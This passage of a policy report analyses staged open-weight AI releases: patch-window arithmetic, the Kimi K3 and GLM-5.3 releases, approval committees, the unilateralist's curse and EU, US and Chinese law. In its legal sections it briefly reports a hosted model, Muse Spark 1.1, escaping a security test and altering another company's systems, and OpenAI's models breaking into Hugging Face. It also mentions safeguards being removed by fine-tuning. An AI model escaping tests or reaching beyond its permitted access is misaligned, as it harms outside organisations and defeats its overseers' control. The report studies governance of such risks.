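If deployment takes three months on average, μ is 4. With λ at 0.95, the illustrative rate Commey uses for attackers, the fraction is 4/4.95, or 0.81. For a three-month window, the bracketed part is 1 − e^(−4.95 × 0.25), or 0.71, and the defender succeeds about 57% of the time. For a six-month window, the bracketed part is 0.92, and the chance of success rises to about 74%.

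The bottom row of this table uses Commey's own deployment rate of 2.5 a year.

| Average time to deploy | Two-week window | Three-month window | Six-month window | One-year window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 36% | 89% | 93% | 93% |
| 3 months | 14% | 57% | 74% | 80% |
| 4.8 months | 9% | 42% | 60% | 70% |

Lengthening the window helps less and less. When deployment takes three months on average, even an unlimited window would succeed only 81% of the time, because some attackers find a substitute first. Faster deployment often helps more. With a three-month window, cutting the average deployment time to six weeks would bring the success rate to about 80%, while doubling the window would bring it to 74%. Paying engineers to write and test repairs may therefore be a better use of money than paying for a longer delay.

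A rival's release can end the window early. If another company publishes an equally capable model in two months, a planned six-month window gives defenders only two, and the chance of success falls from 74% to 45%. A developer should therefore base its estimate on its own release date or the date it expects a public substitute, whichever is earlier.

The formula covers one typical defender, but attackers often need only one weak system. Suppose ten connected companies work independently and each take three months on average to deploy. Even if no attacker found a substitute, the chance that all ten would finish within six months is only about 23%. Commey's formula also leaves out leaks, failed repairs and differences in how quickly defenders deploy, so its results are probably too optimistic for a large group.

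"Deploy" has to mean that users have installed the patch. A patch that a company has published but not yet delivered can show attackers where the flaw is, as Ament and colleagues found with Firefox. Anthropic reports that a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks to patch on average, but that doesn't include the time users take to install it.

Software security researchers normally wait 90 days after finding a flaw before they disclose it, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. A three-month defender-first window allows the full 90 days for a flaw found on the first day, but only about three weeks for one found in the tenth week. A developer could stop the search for new flaws early, or extend the window if defenders are still finding serious ones near the end.

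### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights on 27 July 2026, eleven days after the model's hosted launch. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, noted the upload that day, a download of 1.56 terabytes. SemiAnalysis quotes Moonshot's launch post as promising the weights "by July 27, 2026", so they arrived on the last promised day. (The Jamestown Foundation had them a day early.)

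Moonshot's reason for waiting is unclear. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* (2026), a countdown page on Hugging Face, gave the release date without a reason. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions within days because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. Moonshot had already announced the date, so the shortage can't explain it. But the shortage did give the company a reason not to extend the wait, since other companies could host the model once they had the weights.

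Attackers could subscribe as easily as defenders during the interval, so it gave defenders no head start, but it did allow some testing. UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment on 23 July, which found that K3's safeguards hadn't stopped it from attempting to build exploits or attack simulated networks. But Moonshot's hosting setup limited which tests they could run, and they had to estimate the model's overall hacking ability from a single benchmark with 41 tasks. AISI planned to run its standard tests once the weights were public, when the results could no longer affect the release.

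Z.AI gave selected security partners early access to GLM-5.3 but held the weights back for only about two weeks. If those partners needed three months on average to deploy protection, two weeks would be enough only about 14% of the time. The delay may have been more useful than this suggests, since Z.AI also wanted to strengthen the model's own safety controls. Axios reports that Z.AI claims its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, including over 1,000 serious ones.

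*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out that Z.AI chose temporary restrictions, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their most capable models for hacking. Z.AI has now made the weights public. On the model's Hugging Face page, *GLM-5.3*, Z.AI acknowledges that the model's hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" and lists its scores. The page gives no results from the safety review, so outsiders can't tell from it whether any result would have stopped the release. It shows 410,074 downloads in the previous month and 37 compressed versions, so restricting access now would achieve little.

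Both companies announced a release timetable before they could know what they would learn from the hosted stage. A policy can instead set a date for deciding whether to release the weights, and base that decision on evidence from the hosted stage. The fixed date still guards against indefinite withholding.

### Conditions for advancing, pausing and stopping

Commey recommends tying a defender-first release to milestones, such as tested patches and support for organisations that can't deliver repairs on their own. The sample conditions here follow that advice. A developer would fill in the brackets before the first stage begins.

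| Decision | Sample wording |
|---|---|
| Advance | "We widen access when users have installed repairs for [share] of the critical flaws found so far, we have completed the tests for the next stage, and no condition for pausing applies." |
| Pause | "We keep access at its current level if a test is missing or inconclusive, if a new method defeats our safeguards in more than [share] of attempts, or if a recipient can't account for its access." |
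| Stop | "We cancel the planned release and withdraw access where necessary if the model crosses a red line in the form that the next stage would make available." |

Under the last condition, if the model crossed a red line only when offered as a download, the developer would cancel the weight release and could keep the hosted service running. It would withdraw hosted access only if the service itself had become too dangerous.

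The advance condition also needs a limit, or a few neglected systems could hold up a release forever. Suppose defenders have to repair 80% of 400 critical flaws, which is 320. They repair 150 in the first month, 90 in the second and 10 in the third, for a total of 250. Waiting another month would probably add very few repairs. The developer could pay for help with the remaining 150 flaws, or decide whether the model is still too dangerous to publish while those flaws remain. If defenders had repaired 70 in the third month, they would be at 310, and a short extension would make sense.

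Commey would also reopen the decision when another developer publishes comparable weights, when running costs fall sharply, when people remove the model's safeguards, or when defenders fail to deploy promised protection. A rival's release may be a reason to move to the next stage sooner, because further delay then achieves less. Cheaper computing is usually a reason to wait longer, since more attackers could afford to run the model.

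None of these conditions can reverse the last stage, publishing the weights, so it should require stronger evidence than any earlier stage, and missing evidence should count against it.

### Leaks, favouritism and what hosted use can't show

Each recipient of the weights adds a chance of a leak. If 50 organisations have copies, and each has a 1% chance of leaking them during the window, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. With ten organisations it is about 10%. Meta's LLaMA weights leaked within about a week. Most defenders need only hosted access, so a developer should give out copies only for work that requires them, such as handling records that can't leave a hospital.

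Hosted access can lead to leaks too. A recipient might share its account or lose a list of unrepaired flaws, and that list could be as useful to an attacker as the model. Anthropic had tens of thousands of findings by November, although many were unchecked. A policy should limit who can see the full list and require recipients to report any loss immediately. If the weights leak, the developer should warn defenders at once and reassess its plans, but it shouldn't automatically publish an official copy, because a leaked file may still be harder to find and run than a supported release.

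Choosing the recipients lets a developer favour large customers, political allies or companies in its own country, and give them months to secure their products while their competitors wait. Anthropic's May update described the kind of organisation it had chosen but gave no selection criteria. Anthropic also planned to expand the project with the US and allied governments, although people everywhere use the same software. Some preference for large suppliers is reasonable because their repairs reach the most people. Commey argues, however, that a small group can replace broad access only if it covers a similar range of systems and deploys protection about as quickly.

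A developer can reduce favouritism by publishing its criteria before it chooses recipients, reserving places for small organisations and open-source maintainers, and letting outsiders review refusals. It may have to keep some recipients' names secret for security, but it can publish how many come from each sector and country. Applications from competitors deserve particular attention because the developer has a commercial reason to reject them.

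Even a well-run hosted stage can make open weights seem safer than they are. A few months with little misuse may only mean that the host's filters and account bans work. Criminals who know that the weights are coming also have a good reason to wait, because they will soon be able to use the model unmonitored. Announcing a release date can therefore reduce the misuse observed during the hosted stage, just before the developer relies on it as evidence.

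Hosted fine-tuning shows somewhat more, but a provider that blocks harmful training never sees what that training would have produced. Developers therefore need to do worst-case fine-tuning, as OpenAI did before it published gpt-oss, even if the hosted stages went well. If attackers discover a better fine-tuning method during those stages, the developer should retest the model with that method before publishing the weights.

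## Approval, disclosure and legal limits on the decision

At the end of a staged release, the person who decides whether to publish the weights usually works for a company that will earn more from one choice than the other. A release policy can limit this conflict of interest by dividing the decision among people with different interests and recording their reasons. The law also sets limits, but as of December 2026 it still leaves most of the choice to the developer.

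### Who approves a release

DeepSeek makes separate decisions on offering hosted access to a model and publishing its weights. Its AI Science and Technology Ethics Committee must approve publishing the weights of any model in the two higher tiers. 刘 reports that the committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, and can invite outside experts when necessary. The members come from management and from the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, according to 程. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek also requires the teams that test a model to be independent of those that manage its release.

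Testers' independence from the release team matters because a tester whose manager has promised a launch date has a reason to stop looking for problems. It helps only if the testers' findings reach the committee without the release team editing them.

Neither 刘 nor 程 mentions how the committee votes, though the voting rule could decide a close case. If the committee has seven members, one from each group, and decides by simple majority, the members from management, model, product and operations could approve a release that the safety, legal and policy members all oppose. Requiring the safety member's agreement would prevent this but would also let one person block a release indefinitely. A compromise is to let the safety member force a delay and a second review by outsiders.

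The committee also doesn't have to approve models in the lowest tier, so whoever assigns the tiers decides which models the committee sees. This is another reason to put near-ties in the middle tier.

At some American companies, it is unclear whether a safety body can stop the executives. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a panel of experts graded nine developers, recommended that OpenAI's leadership give up its power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group. It was also unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement. The index gave DeepSeek an F, but the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, six months before DeepSeek published its policy.

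Developers could strengthen approval by also requiring it from outside the company. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template for an imaginary developer, based mainly on the EU's Code of Practice. Before that developer uses a model that can greatly speed up AI research, even internally, a governance board and a third-party organisation must both approve the argument that it is safe. The same double approval would suit publishing weights, which is harder to reverse than internal use.

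METR's template also contains a rule that is not subject to a vote. If a model could significantly help non-experts make chemical or biological weapons capable of killing more than 100 people, the developer would not publish its weights. A flat rule protects the committee from commercial pressure, but it stays in place when defences improve unless the company rewrites the policy.

The approval process also has to control the upload. Microsoft's researchers released WizardLM 2 without a required test, and a committee can't prevent that if one researcher can publish the files alone. A company can require two people to unlock the publishing account, one of them from outside the release team, and have them confirm by checksum that the file is the one the committee approved.

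### What goes on record

DeepSeek publishes a model card, a document describing the model, with every release. According to 程, the new policy requires the card to confirm that the company assessed the model, list the risk areas covered, summarise the results (including any from outside evaluators) and give the reasons for releasing it. The card also covers the licence, the training data and the model's known limitations.

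The company keeps the most important document, the safety-margin analysis for top-tier models, in its internal records. Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because if a published analysis showed that a model lacked only two of the abilities needed for an attack, attackers would know which two to train in. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from judging whether the analysis is careful or merely reassuring.

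Outsiders can still check several of DeepSeek's promises.

| Promise | What an outsider can check | What DeepSeek could add |
|---|---|---|
| The model is in the right tier | Test the download against the best open-weight model | Scores for each risk area |
| The model passed tests without guardrails | Repeat the tests on the download | The methods and the number of attempts |
| The committee approved the release | Only that the company says so | The date, the vote and any dissent |
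| The testers were independent | Very little | A report from an outside auditor |
| A top-tier model has a sufficient safety margin | Whether altered versions cross a red line | A checksum of the analysis, and an auditor with access to it |

The first two checks are easier for a published model than for a hosted one, because outsiders can run the model without the provider's filters. But they can do this only after the release, when a bad result can no longer stop it. To make the checks useful, a developer has to give the model to some outside evaluators before release and let them publish what they find.

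DeepSeek could keep its margin analysis private and still commit to it by publishing a checksum of the finished document in the model card. If something went wrong, an auditor could ask for the document and use the checksum to confirm that nobody had changed it since the release. This would show that DeepSeek wrote the analysis before the release, but not that the analysis was any good.

Model cards also leave out models that the company never released. A yearly count of the models it assessed, delayed, altered and refused to publish would give outsiders some idea of whether the process ever stops a release. They also need a permanent, dated copy of the policy to compare with the company's conduct, because documents can disappear from company websites, as DeepSeek's did within a day.

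### Commitments that developers changed

Developers can easily promise to stop at a red line when no model is near it. By mid-2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if they approached their red lines, according to the Future of Life Institute. Some cited what competitors might do. The institute's reviewers complained of a "moving goalpost" and asked Anthropic to reverse the change it had made in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

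The companies have a serious argument for these changes, since a developer that stops work alone may fall behind less careful rivals without making anyone safer. That argument is a weaker excuse for breaking a promise about weights, because a company can keep developing and hosting a model without releasing its weights.

Commitments to openness change too. In July 2024, Mark Zuckerberg published a letter titled *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, but a year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. Muse Spark then went from closed to open in 2026. Alibaba offered the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 only through its API, then returned to publishing the weights of its top models with Qwen 3.8. Webster thinks Alibaba most likely withheld the Qwen 3.6 weights for business reasons, because it also sells cloud computing.

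Some changes have made releases more cautious. OpenAI twice postponed the open-weight model that became gpt-oss. The second time, in July 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company needed more safety tests and couldn't take the weights back once they were out. OpenAI published them in August. 刘 reports that, more recently, OpenAI paused internal training to meet its safety standards and Anthropic postponed the start of its next model's training from November to January. Voluntary rules can therefore hold even when they delay a company's work, though 刘 doubts that they always will when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

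A policy shouldn't forbid changes, because a developer learns things that justify them. The suspicious kind is a looser rule that arrives just as a model is about to fail the old one. A waiting period would make that harder:

> "We publish every change to this policy with our reasons. A change that makes it easier to publish weights takes effect after [period] and does not apply to any model we have already begun testing."

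Under this clause, a company could still tighten its rules overnight.

### The unilateralist's curse

Even if a developer follows its release policy perfectly, the policy covers only that developer. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg imagine scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most think publishing the discovery is too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and soon everyone knows the details.

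When several people can each take the same step alone, and each judges its value with some error, the most optimistic one decides for everybody. The step therefore happens more often than it should, even if nobody is reckless and everyone wants the best outcome.

Suppose five developers each have a model that would do more harm than good if published, and each has an independent 10% chance of publishing it. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. The table shows how that chance changes under other arrangements.

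| Arrangement | Chance that at least one developer wrongly publishes |
|---|---|
| All five decide alone | 41% |
| One developer cuts its chance of error to 1% | 35% |
| One developer never publishes | 34% |
| Four developers cut their chance of error to 1% | 14% |
| All five use one test and share its errors | 10% |
| Each needs a second opinion, independent and equally reliable | 5% |

One developer's excellent policy lowers the total by only six percentage points. To bring it down to 10% while still deciding separately, all five developers would have to cut their chance of error to about 2%. These numbers are invented, and real mistakes aren't independent because developers use many of the same tests. Real models would also differ, so some wrong releases could do more damage than others.

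Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies for the unilateralist's curse. Developers can share their evidence before anyone acts, or leave the decision to the group or an institution. A developer can also correct for the curse on its own. If it is the only one willing to publish, it should ask whether the others have noticed something it missed.

OpenAI and Anthropic earn money from hosted access, so their decision to keep weights private doesn't show that they think a particular release would be dangerous. Their test results are much better evidence of the risk. A developer considering publishing its weights could ask a competitor with no plans to publish its own to test the model, and rely more on the competitor's findings than on its release decisions.

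Giving every developer a veto would create the opposite problem. If a model is safe and each of five developers has an independent 10% chance of wrongly objecting, at least one would block its release 41% of the time. With a majority vote, the chance of a wrong decision in either direction would be under 1%. But letting competitors vote on one another's products would raise serious antitrust problems, and they would have commercial reasons to vote no.

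### Shared standards

A shared standard is the more practical response because each company still makes its own decision but agrees to common tests and limits. In the table, one common test does better than five separate tests of equal quality because five developers no longer have five separate chances to make a mistake. However, when the common test fails, it fails for every developer. A second opinion from a team that uses different methods reduces the risk further.

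Developers already have parts of such a standard. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, companies including Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and Zhipu AI (now Z.AI) promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. DeepSeek wasn't among the signatories, but it now takes its red lines from a framework that other Chinese organisations wrote. But each company chooses its own thresholds, so two companies can keep the same promise and reach opposite decisions about the same model.

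Shared standards also make developers less afraid to move first. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI have both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries stop at the same time on verifiable terms. Neither company has defined what would trigger a pause or who would judge compliance. A standard for weights could start smaller, with developers agreeing on which tests to run on altered versions of a model, which results to share, and how much notice to give before publishing.

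The main weakness is that a developer can stay out. If four of the five developers cut their error to 1%, the remaining risk is 14%, most of it from the fifth. Only governments can make that developer take part.

### What the law requires in December 2026

| Rule | Status | Does it cover published weights? | What it leaves to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding | Yes, and most strictly for models with systemic risk | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable, though regulators can challenge the answer |
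| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Yes | Its own risk tiers and safety margins |
| US federal review | Voluntary | American open-weight models are exempt | The whole release decision |
| California's SB 53 | Binding | Yes, for the largest models | The content of its safety policy, which a large developer then has to follow |
| China's AI export controls | Draft, with advance registration until the final list takes effect | Yes, with an exemption for technology that is already public | The safety decision, although exporting may need a licence |

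None of these rules sets a level of capability above which publishing weights is illegal.

### The European Union

The AI Act applies to companies anywhere in the world that offer general-purpose models in the EU. Open-source models are exempt from some of its documentation duties, but a model with "systemic risk" loses that exemption. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer of such a model must test it (including with simulated attacks), reduce the risks it could pose across the EU, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

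A common estimate of training compute is six operations per active weight for each token of training text. A model with 41 billion active weights, as many as Inkling has, would take about 7.4 × 10²⁴ operations to train on 30 trillion tokens, which is below the threshold, and about 1.1 × 10²⁵ to train on 45 trillion, which is above it. This difference in compute is little indication of how dangerous either model is, so a release policy needs its own capability tests.

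Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a licence that restricts who may use a model commercially doesn't count as open source. Muse Spark Open's special terms for large companies would therefore probably disqualify the model from the open-source exemption, whatever its size.

Companies can use the voluntary Code of Practice to show how they meet the Act's requirements, but following it "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance", according to the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). Signatories define their own risk tiers and go ahead only if they judge the risk acceptable. They must justify that judgement, including the safety margin, in a report to the EU's AI Office. A regulator could therefore see the kind of analysis that DeepSeek keeps internal, while the public might get only a summary. Meta declined to sign in July 2025 but must still comply with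 the Act.

According to METR's template, the Code's duty to secure unreleased weights doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than at least one open-weight model on the market. This exception is sensible for a single weak model, but it broadens as companies release the weights of more capable models, so one company's release can relax other companies' security requirements.

The AI Office's powers to enforce these rules took effect on 2 August 2026. 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that the Office can demand documents, access models for testing, order changes and have a model taken off the market. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The higher figure applies, so a startup with a turnover of €100 million could owe €15 million, and a company with €10 billion could owe €300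 million.

Taking a model off the market works well for a hosted service but can't recall downloaded weights, so the threat of a fine matters more for an open release. The EU AI Act doesn't require the AI Office to approve a model before publication. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff just before the enforcement powers took effect.

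The office's first formal step was to send information requests to providers on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By late November, the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Regulators may need help from insiders to learn about problems in time. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped write the Act, complained that the EU had learned from a company blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. The Commission has since opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers and another for public complaints.

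### The United States

In June 2026, President Trump signed an order inviting developers to give the government early access to their models. The order set up a voluntary 30-day review window but gave the government no power to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

The administration finished the detailed framework in August. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026), citing people familiar with the framework, reports that it asks to review only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability and exempts open models from American companies. The White House had no plans to publish the framework, according to *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026), and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI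 models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that it was still unpublished. Developers therefore can't cite its text to settle borderline cases.

The exemption covers the riskier kind of release. A company that hosts a model with exceptional hacking skills is asked to submit it for testing, even though it could still switch the model off. The same company wouldn't be asked to if it planned to publish the weights, which it couldn't recall. This gap matters less while American open-weight models trail the best closed ones, because weaker models wouldn't qualify for review anyway. It would matter a great deal if a leading company published its best model.

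MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, wants Congress to make testing mandatory for both open-weight and hosted models. His example is Muse Spark 1.1, a hosted model that escaped a badly configured security test and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, and MacCarthy sees no reason why publication should exempt that version from the same tests. Critics say a ban on dangerous weights would be unenforceable. He replies that the government could still enforce it against hosting platforms and cloud companies, though that wouldn't stop an attacker who already had a copy and the hardware to run it.

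The review may also be less voluntary than it sounds. Industry executives told Ramkumar that skipping it would be risky, particularly if safety concerns came up later. The government had already used its export powers against Anthropic's hosted models in June. An exemption from testing therefore may not protect a developer of open weights from every other federal power.

California's SB 53 has been binding since January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, so it would not cover either version of the 41-billion-weight model. Publishing weights counts as deployment under the law because it makes a model available for others to use, modify or copy.

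Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety policy, follow it, and explain any significant change within 30 days. They must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment before or at release. Smaller developers of such models only have to publish basic information and, like larger ones, report serious safety incidents to the state. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which the larger developers could easily afford.

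SB 53 can turn a developer's own promise into a legal duty, although it doesn't specify when a developer must withhold weights. Suppose a large company's policy allows it to publish a model only if the most dangerous altered version still lacks two of the abilities needed for an attack. If the company publishes a model whose most dangerous altered version lacks only one, it may have broken the law as well as its policy. A company that had promised only to "consider appropriate safeguards" would face much less legal risk. The law therefore gives lawyers a reason to keep policies vague, which regulators could counter by asking for measurable limits.

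### China

The Chinese government has legal and other means to stop companies from publishing weights, but it has allowed the leading releases. Webster expects it to intervene only if it sees security risks that developers can't reduce and that outweigh the economic and reputational benefits. Chinese open models also trail the American frontier, so officials may expect to see new dangers in American models first and still have time to block a Chinese release. Relying on that delay would be risky if a Chinese company took the lead.

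China's official guidance covers the release of weights in general terms. In September 2025, an influential standards body released version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which responds to the spread of open-source models and includes a scheme for grading risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The framework guides companies but sets no binding threshold for publishing weights.

On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, some involving models. The draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for other open-source exports. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register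 exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

The exemption would clearly help someone who reposted Kimi K3, since its weights are already public. A new model's weights aren't yet public, so a first release might still need the simplified licence if the model is on the list. The final rules could settle this differently. For now, a Chinese developer should avoid promising a release date before it knows whether it needs permission, because a public deadline would pressure its safety committee and the officials reviewing the export.
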